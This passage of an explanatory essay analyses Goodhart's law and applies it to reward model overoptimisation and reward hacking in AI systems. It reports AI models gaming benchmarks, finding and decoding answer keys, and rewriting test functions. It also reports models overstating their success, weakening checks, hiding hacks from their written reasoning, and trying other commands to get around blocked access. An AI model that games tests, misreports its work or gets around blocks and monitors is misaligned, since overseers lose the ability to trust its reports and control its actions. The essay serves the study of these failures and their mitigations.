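In the other subtypes, the regulator creates the problem by offering a reward, which adds the measure to whatever the agent already wanted: $G_A^{\text{new}} = G_A + M_R$. The name "cobra effect" comes from a story, which Manheim and Garrabrant call "supposed", that the British in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. This is a normal cobra effect, in which the agent changes a cause of the measure that the regulator had overlooked. In a non-causal cobra effect, the agent makes regressional or extremal failure worse by searching harder among the available options, without changing the causes. LessWrong's *Goodhart's Law* retells a Soviet story that seems to fit, in which a factory judged by the number of shoes it made started making tiny ones.

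*Some Comments* also argues that the adversarial category is too broad, and that mixing a definition based on agents with others based on statistics makes it hard to show that the categories don't overlap. Manheim replies that every failure involving several agents is one of the single-agent failures, caused by conflicting goals or poor coordination. On that view, "adversarial" describes who causes a failure, while the other three names describe how it happens.

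### When does more optimisation do harm?

With normal noise, pushing a measure higher always raises the expected goal. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that this depends on the tails of the error, meaning how quickly very large errors become rare. Suppose the goal lies between 0 and 1, and the regulator accepts every option whose measure exceeds a threshold. For three invented error distributions, the table shows how many times more likely the best option is than the worst to exceed the threshold.

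| Error | Bar at 2 | Bar at 4 | Bar at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 7 | 43 | about 15,000 |
| Exponential: errors above $x$ have probability $e^{-2x}$ | 7.4 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| Power law: errors above $x$ have probability $1/x^3$, for $x \ge 1$ | 8 | 2.4 | 1.4 |

If the measure's error is normally distributed, raising the threshold for accepting an option favours good options more and more strongly. If the error is exponential, the advantage stops growing and the expected value of the goal levels off. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this weak Goodhart, because further optimisation is useless but harmless. If the error follows a power law, an option that clears a very high threshold almost certainly does so because of a huge error, and its quality hardly matters. The expected value of the goal rises at first, then falls back to what it would have been without selection. While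 it is falling, the measure is negatively correlated with the goal among the accepted options, which they call strong Goodhart.

When a measure's errors have thick tails, its correlation with the goal gives a rough guide to how selective a regulator can safely be. At a correlation of 0.9, accepting fewer than the top 49% may be counterproductive. Safely picking the top 1% takes a correlation of 0.99995. But this guide is too pessimistic for some goals. In one example, the goal also had a thick tail, and optimisation became harmful only at around the top one in four million, whereas the guide would have put the limit near one in 256. If the goal has a thicker tail than the error, the measure works best at the extremes.

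These proofs assume that the error is independent of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop that assumption in two cases. If the goal and the error $\xi$ are jointly normal with covariance $c$, and the goal varies more than the error, then for a high bar $m$

$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M > m] \approx \frac{\mathrm{Var}(G) + c}{\mathrm{Var}(G) + \mathrm{Var}(\xi) + 2c}\; m$$

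The goal keeps rising as the bar rises, whatever the covariance, even though the correlation between goal and measure among the accepted options fades to zero. This case is therefore called benign Goodhart. A regulator who watched only that correlation would stop raising the bar too early.

In their other case, the errors are thick-tailed and tend to be largest when the goal is low. Selection then drives the expected goal towards zero, the worst possible value, whereas with independent errors it would only return to its average without selection. Surprisingly, the goal falls faster when the tail is thinner. If the goal averages 1 without selection, accepting only options that score above 10 cuts it to about 0.01 when the chance of an error above $x$ falls as $1/x^2$, and to about 0.001 when it falls as $1/x^3$. The effect of selection therefore depends on which options have the large errors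 as well as on how thick the tail is. Both papers work with particular families of distributions, and nobody has a general theorem for realistic goals.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) treats a measure as a limited amount of information about the goal. In its model, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises such a measure causes a catastrophe unless the measure contains an astronomical amount of information. If the agent's capability is limited, there is always some measure it can maximise that improves on the status quo. The paper calls this Goldilocks' law.

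### Overoptimised reward models

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict which answer they prefer. The language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model's score is the measure, and people's actual preferences are the goal.

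Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of how this goes wrong. Human judgements were too expensive to collect in the numbers they needed, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the humans. They used its choices to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and then optimised against the proxies. One method was best-of-$n$, which draws $n$ answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. The other was reinforcement learning. They measured the amount of optimisation by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence, which is a measure of how far the model's answers have moved from those of the original model. The gold score followed two simple curves:

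$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Under both best-of-$n$ and reinforcement learning, the gold score rises and then falls while the proxy score keeps climbing. Under best-of-$n$, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. The formula, chosen from results for $n$ up to 1,000, correctly predicted results for $n$ up to 60,000. Larger proxies trained on more data gave higher gold scores.

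Gao and colleagues used the four variants to interpret the curves. If noise were the only problem, the gold score would always rise with the proxy score, so they attribute the fall, and the coefficient $\beta$, mainly to extremal failure. They think regressional failure explains why the gold score initially rises more slowly than the proxy score. Causal failure would look much the same in their data. An example of causal failure would be a reward model that favours length because informative answers tend to be long, even though making an answer longer doesn't make it more informative.

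"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" leaves out adversarial failure because its models, from the GPT-3 generation, weren't capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately. It warns that its curves might break down for more capable models. The experiment also can't show what happens when human judges choose answers that only look good, since the gold model stood in for those judges and its choices were correct by definition.

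Later work has found the same rise and fall elsewhere. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a language model was trained to answer medical questions, with rewards based on written grading criteria. Its score on a separate test peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps and then declined, while the score it was training on rose to 72%. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), overoptimisation also appears in methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. The survey also reports that, where there is a reward model, retraining it on new feedback slows overoptimisation, with diminishing returns.

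The effect of model size is less clear. Gao and colleagues found about equal overoptimisation in language models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites a later experiment, without separate reward models, in which a model with 6.9 billion parameters overoptimised less than one with 1 billion. It also cites evidence that more capable agents often exploit flawed rewards more.

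The benefit of more preference data grows slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) predicts that the amount of optimisation the data can support, measured by KL divergence, grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the range used in the experiments, therefore only about doubles that amount and raises the best achievable gain by about 40%. The experiments, which used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, fit this prediction well and clearly rule out gains that grow in proportion to the data.

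True reward doesn't always rise and then fall as a proxy is optimised. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy that always scores 5 points too high still ranks every answer correctly, so optimising it does no harm. The paper also describes work by Khalaf and colleagues in which true reward can improve throughout, decline from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on the conditions.

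Developers usually try to prevent overoptimisation by penalising KL divergence from the original model. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty worked no better than stopping early. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that it can fail completely if the reward model's errors have heavy tails. For example, if one in every thousand of a model's answers earned an undeserved reward of 10,000, its average reward would rise by about 10. The model would barely differ from the original, so the penalty would be small, but its answers would be no more useful. If the errors have light tails and are independent of quality, optimisation under the penalty does produce useful answers. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models that appeared to have light tails, but they doubt that the errors are independent of quality. Best-of-$n$ may be safer when tails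 are heavy, since *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that it avoids the severe form of this failure for some heavy-tailed rewards.

### Where gaming and performative prediction fit

Garrabrant's post already counts gaming a known metric as adversarial. Any more specific label is a matter of interpretation, but the earlier example of loan applicants looks like a normal cobra effect. The loan is the reward, and faking points is metric manipulation, done by the applicant rather than the regulator. Real improvement, such as paying down debts, doesn't count as a failure of the measure.

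A deployed model that alters its own data is closest to the causal variant. Manheim and Garrabrant's example of causal failure is someone who uses a model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills, and builds so many that they slow the wind. El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe the same problem for algorithms, where the measure is performance on fixed test data and the goal is performance on the data that the distribution map gives after deployment. They simulated a recommendation algorithm whose users grow attached to whatever they have been shown, and a test that underestimated this attachment. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the test score correlated at 0.8 with users' real satisfaction. But the version with the best test score had a satisfaction of 986, while the best available was 56,539.

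The match isn't perfect, because a prediction can also help make itself true, as the pollster's forecast did, and in that case the measure hasn't failed. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) raises a different objection. It denies that performative prediction is just Goodhart's law repackaged, because performative prediction doesn't require anyone to manipulate anything. When a navigation app recommends a route and the route becomes congested, the drivers were only trying to get home. This is a good reason not to treat performativity as a kind of gaming, but a weaker reason to keep it out of the taxonomy, since the windmill example doesn't involve manipulation either.

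Regressional failure can occur without anyone responding to the measure. A basketball scout doesn't change recruits' heights by measuring them, but the tallest recruit will still probably not be the best player.

Hiding a measure can help only where someone is responding to it. Garrabrant suggests secrecy only for adversarial failure, and doubts that it would work against a superintelligent adversary. Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, adds that an organisation can choose its metrics at random or after the fact, but notes that all of these methods reduce fairness and transparency. None of them removes noise from a credit score or makes a straight line fit a curve. Even when people do respond, secrecy doesn't always help. A borrower whose high interest rate pushes her into default has to pay it whether or not she knows how the bank set it. Hiding the traffic forecast would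 prevent the jam but leave drivers without a forecast.

The variants often occur together, and fixing one can leave the others in place. Garrabrant notes that an adversary may find it easiest to work at the extremes, where there are few cases to manipulate. A bank that hides its formula might stop applicants from faking but still overestimate its highest-scoring applicants, some of whom were just lucky.

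## Do AI systems game their objectives as people game a score?

In 2020, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind published a collection of examples of AI systems meeting their objectives in ways nobody wanted. A simulated boat went round in circles collecting power-ups instead of finishing its race. A robot claw meant to grab a ball hovered in front of it, which made the person judging think the claw had grabbed the ball. Krakovna and colleagues called this specification gaming, and compared it to a student copying the right homework answers instead of learning the material. When the objective is a training reward, researchers usually call it reward hacking.

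Other alignment writers borrow less from human cases. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* uses Goodhart's law to explain why it is hard to load human values into a system, since designers can only give it a proxy for those values. It adopts the law's four variants, but its argument doesn't require anyone to have a motive. They argue that a search through a rich enough space of possible systems is bound to find some that behave like adversaries. Rogero's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, often uses the word "cheat" but bases its argument on what AI systems have done rather than on human cases.

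### Recent evidence

By 2025, some models were hacking tests in ways that looked deliberate. Rogero cites an experiment by METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced models, in which a model hacked its task in 80% of attempts. Adding "Please do not cheat" to the prompt made no difference. The rate rose to 95% when the prompt asked the model to use only methods the task's designer likely intended, and no wording in METR's table brought it below 70%.

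AI models were still gaming tests in 2026. METR reported that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack an early version of one programming benchmark in about 80% of its attempts. Cursor, which makes coding software, had another AI model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at a different benchmark, and judged that 63% of the successes came from retrieving a known solution. In July, OpenAI models that were apparently trying to cheat on their assigned tests carried out cyberattacks on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and benchmarks.

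Rates like these depend heavily on the task and don't measure how often models cheat in ordinary use. The research group Transluce examined real coding sessions and found many cases in which models overstated their success or weakened checks, but it judged only about 2% of the sessions severe. It is also unclear whether more capable models cheat more. Rogero describes two studies in which they generally did, with a different company's models as the exception in each, and a third in which more capable models cheated less.

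Trying to train the behaviour away can make it harder to see. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The model's open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of hacks it carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

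The fuller account is in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Features of the model's solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common during the run. If hacks increased by the same amount, the number that the model didn't discuss roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the penalty didn't depend on the reasoning, the model kept discussing hacks about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty made the model discuss them less. The run was small and not part of any production model, so the exact percentages may not hold for other models.

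This is another case of Goodhart's law, since the written reasoning became a worse measure of hacking once training put pressure on it.

### A worker with several tasks

In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that a worker with several tasks will shift effort towards the ones that are easy to measure. For example, a teacher paid according to test results may spend less time on what the test leaves out. Wang and Huang (2026) apply this model to AI in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, which is the strongest formal version of the comparison between AI systems and people who game a score.

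In their model, a system divides a fixed amount of effort among several qualities of its work, with diminishing returns to each. The designer gives quality $i$ a true weight $w_i$, and the reward gives it a weight $r_i$, which is zero if nobody measures it. The system then behaves as if its weight on that quality were

$$\tilde{w}_i = \lambda r_i + (1-\lambda)\, w_i$$

Here $\lambda$ is the share of behaviour driven by reward rather than by the true goal. Wang and Huang prove that if $\lambda$ is above zero and some quality goes unmeasured, the system puts no more effort into that quality than the designer would want, and its work as a whole is worth less than it could have been.

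Suppose clarity and accuracy matter equally in an assistant's answers, and each improves with the square root of the effort spent on it. The reward gives clarity its true weight but ignores accuracy. The assistant does best by dividing its effort in proportion to the squares of its weights. If it weighs the reward and the true goal equally ($\lambda = 0.5$), its weights are 1 for clarity and 0.5 for accuracy, so it spends 80% of its effort on clarity and 20% on accuracy. The total value is then $\sqrt{0.8} + \sqrt{0.2} = 1.34$, compared with 1.41 for an even split.

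| Weight of reward in behaviour ($\lambda$) | Effort on clarity | Effort on accuracy | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 20% | 5% |
| 0.9 | 99% | 1% | 23% |
| 1 | 100% | 0 | 29% |

The theorem applies to every row but the first and last, and the loss ranges from almost nothing to more than a quarter. The theorem proves that there will be some distortion, but not how much. Wang and Huang conclude that reward hacking is "not a correctable bug", but a developer who lowered $\lambda$ from 0.9 to 0.5 would have corrected most of it.

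The proof also assumes that at least one quality earns no reward. Wang and Huang infer this from the fact that an evaluation has fewer dimensions than the work it evaluates. That doesn't follow, because a single overall score that gave clarity and accuracy their true weights would have only one dimension and cause no distortion. In reply to a similar objection, they say that one score lets a system improve in only one direction, but one direction is enough if it's the right one. Their conclusion is still plausible, because nobody knows how to build such a score for most real tasks. But it depends on how good evaluations are in practice, which can't be derived from the axioms.

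Wang and Huang's most alarming claim concerns AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks. Ten tools can interact in 45 pairs and a hundred tools in 4,950, so testing every interaction quickly becomes impractical. They infer that as an agent gets more tools, the share of qualities that anyone measures falls towards zero and hacking gets worse without limit.

The first part of this seems right if enough of the pairs matter, but the second part doesn't follow from it. Suppose the assistant has 100 equally important qualities and the reward covers only one. With $\lambda = 0.5$, that quality gets about 4% of the effort instead of 1%, the other 99 share the rest equally, and the total value falls by only 0.5%. In this example, measuring half the qualities does more damage than measuring only one, because it draws effort away from the other half.

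The example leaves out hacking that involves faking. The assistant neglects accuracy, but its effort on clarity does make the answers clearer. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* sorts hacks by what they exploit, and its list ranges from long-winded answers to rewriting the tests. The multi-task model fits the long-winded answers well. For the rest, Wang and Huang conjecture that above some level of capability a system benefits from making its work harder to evaluate, though they say they haven't proved it.

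### How far can developers reduce it?

In some recent experiments, reward hacking fell close to zero. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) gave a 27-billion-parameter model programming tasks with deliberately wrong tests, so that it could pass only by cheating. It cheated on 27% of them. Adding a list of principles against reward hacking to the prompt cut this to 2%.

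They also tried changing the model's internal activity while it worked. From a small number of labelled examples, they found a direction in that activity associated with hacking, and pushed the activity away from it. The best version cut cheating to 0%, and the share of ordinary problems the model solved rose from 75% to 82%. A gentler version, which was applied only when the activity passed a threshold, kept cheating at 3% or lower. The method also reduced hacking on tasks that didn't involve programming. But the main results come from one model and one set of tasks, and another AI model did the labelling.

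*Steering RL Training* describes attempts to stop a model from learning to hack. The researchers rewarded a small model for solving programming problems and left a loophole that let it replace the function that tested its code. Before training, the model did this or tried to in 0.09% of cases. Without any intervention, it learned to hack in every run, and by the end it hacked 79% of the time. Penalising every hack reduced the rate to about 0%, and discarding the hacked answers, so that they had no effect on training, reduced it to 0.9%.

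Those results used a perfect detector, which developers rarely have. When the researchers made the detector wrong 10% of the time, average hacking was 15%, because one of three runs learned the hack anyway. Hacking stayed at 0% with a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, even though the probe was right only about 80% of the time during training. The researchers suspect that it picked up early signs of hacking. In some runs, the model learned to exploit the detector's flaws.

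This evidence weakens the claim that hacking has to be severe. It does not refute Wang and Huang, since a model that never cheats on one benchmark may still neglect something nobody measures. Rogero is less optimistic, noting that more capable models find more ways to cheat on hard tasks and that no known fix holds up as capabilities grow quickly.

### Systems that change their own data

The hacks so far exploit a fixed task. A system can also score better by making its future data easier to predict, which is steering in the sense used for performative prediction. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, built a simple test of whether learning algorithms do this. A learner predicts two numbers that are both zero on average, so the best predictions are zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one, the other becomes perfectly predictable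 in the next round. The learner can therefore reduce its later error by accepting a larger error now.

Ordinary training almost never produced this trick, because it corrects only present errors. Krueger and colleagues then trained many learners side by side, and at intervals replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Training still corrected each learner only for present errors, but those that happened to predict above 0.5 had easier data later, so they scored well and were copied. In large populations, the trick often spread.

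Making the same change to a simulated news recommender raised its accuracy and shifted readers' interests faster and further. The researchers had built the simulation so that showing readers an article made them more interested in its topic. The result shows that selection can strengthen such a feedback loop, but it isn't evidence about any real news site. As a remedy, the researchers moved the learners between copies of the environment, so that one learner's investment benefited another. This worked well in the simple tests but failed in the recommender.

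Pan, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*, found that a language model can get into a feedback loop after training. In their example, an agent tasked with increasing engagement on Twitter rereads its earlier tweets and makes the next ones more controversial, which raises both engagement and toxicity. Testing the model on a fixed set of questions can't reveal this, because the effects of its output are never fed back to it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner cite the paper as a link between performativity and reward hacking.

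Since then, a loop of this sort has appeared in ChatGPT. According to Rogero's summary of OpenAI's explanation, the company built a reward model to give ChatGPT a "Nerdy" personality, and the reward model happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. ChatGPT learned to mention them, OpenAI used its answers to train new models, and several versions mentioned goblins excessively. The loop is performative because the models' output changed the data that trained later models, but there is no sign that this made anything easier to predict, so it isn't steering.

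Existing theory does not yet fully account for these cases. Maier, Maier and David (2025) list performativity among the reasons training falls short of its objective in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, but leave it out of their main argument because they consider the existing results too preliminary.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The biggest weakness in the analogy is that a developer's training shapes whatever aims an AI system ends up with, whereas loan applicants want the loan before they've heard of the credit score. This is partly good news, because training might reduce a system's interest in faking, while a bank has no way to reduce an applicant's. Rogero describes a stranger option called inoculation prompting, in which developers tell a model during training that hacking is acceptable. If the model then hacks, it is at least following instructions, so it is less likely to learn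 that breaking them is rewarded. The method has known gaps, and in *Steering RL Training* it offered only modest protection.

Training can also give a system aims that nobody chose. OpenAI and Apollo Research tested a model called o3 in cases where a person's instructions conflicted with what the grader would reward, and it increasingly favoured the grader as training went on. Anthropic found that a model that learned to hack its rewards also became much more likely to deceive, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. By contrast, we wouldn't expect a loan applicant who faked 30 points on a credit score to start sabotaging the bank. Maier and colleagues add that training never fully achieves its objective, because the model, the data and the search are all limited, so the system may pursue something that is neither the goal nor the measure.

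Secrecy is also weaker protection against a system in training. An applicant has to guess the bank's formula, and might apply for only a few loans in her life. A model in training makes many thousands of attempts and receives a reward for each, so it can learn which behaviour is rewarded without seeing the formula. In *Steering RL Training*, the prompt named the function that would test the code but never mentioned that the model could replace that function. The model still found the loophole within about 100 training steps, with 16 attempts at each problem it saw.

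A private benchmark may still be hard for developers to game, because a test that is never used in training can stay secret for longer. Even then, the model taking the test may look for the answers, which few loan applicants could do with a bank's scoring rule. Rogero reports that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking, then found the answer key online and decoded it. Anthropic documented two successful attempts and sixteen failed ones.

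Gaming is also harder to deter in AI systems. In the loan example, raising the cutoff worked only because faking points was costly. A model has no such expense when it hacks, and *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* argues that hacking often takes less computation than doing the task properly. Developers can add a deterrent, such as a penalty for hacking, but they have to get the penalty right. A detector that is often wrong also penalises honest solutions, and in *Steering RL Training* this made the model worse at programming. This is the closest parallel here to the social burden on honest borrowers, although the developer bears it.

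A system can also game its objective without intending to. Krueger and colleagues' learners didn't plan ahead, and selection kept the ones whose predictions happened to score well. In Rogero's medical example, a model trained to detect pneumonia in chest scans learned to recognise hospitals where pneumonia was common, and then did much worse on unfamiliar scans. In strategic classification, by contrast, people see the rule and work out their best response.

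The evidence on current language models is mixed. According to *why do models task game*, models that misreport their work often show no plan to deceive in their written reasoning, and typically just start summarising what they've done. But in one benchmark that Rogero cites, 72% of hacking episodes came with an explicit rationale. Neither finding is conclusive, because written reasoning is an imperfect guide to what a model is doing, as Google's training run showed.

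Intent matters most when developers close a loophole. A habit that training has selected may disappear along with the loophole that rewarded it, or carry over only to similar cases. The model in *Steering RL Training* kept hacking after the researchers made the fairly small change of renaming the test function. A system that reasons about how to beat the grader can look for a different loophole, and some agents already do. When the developers of the Qwen models blocked certain commands that gave access to the code-hosting site GitHub, their agents tried other commands to get around the block.
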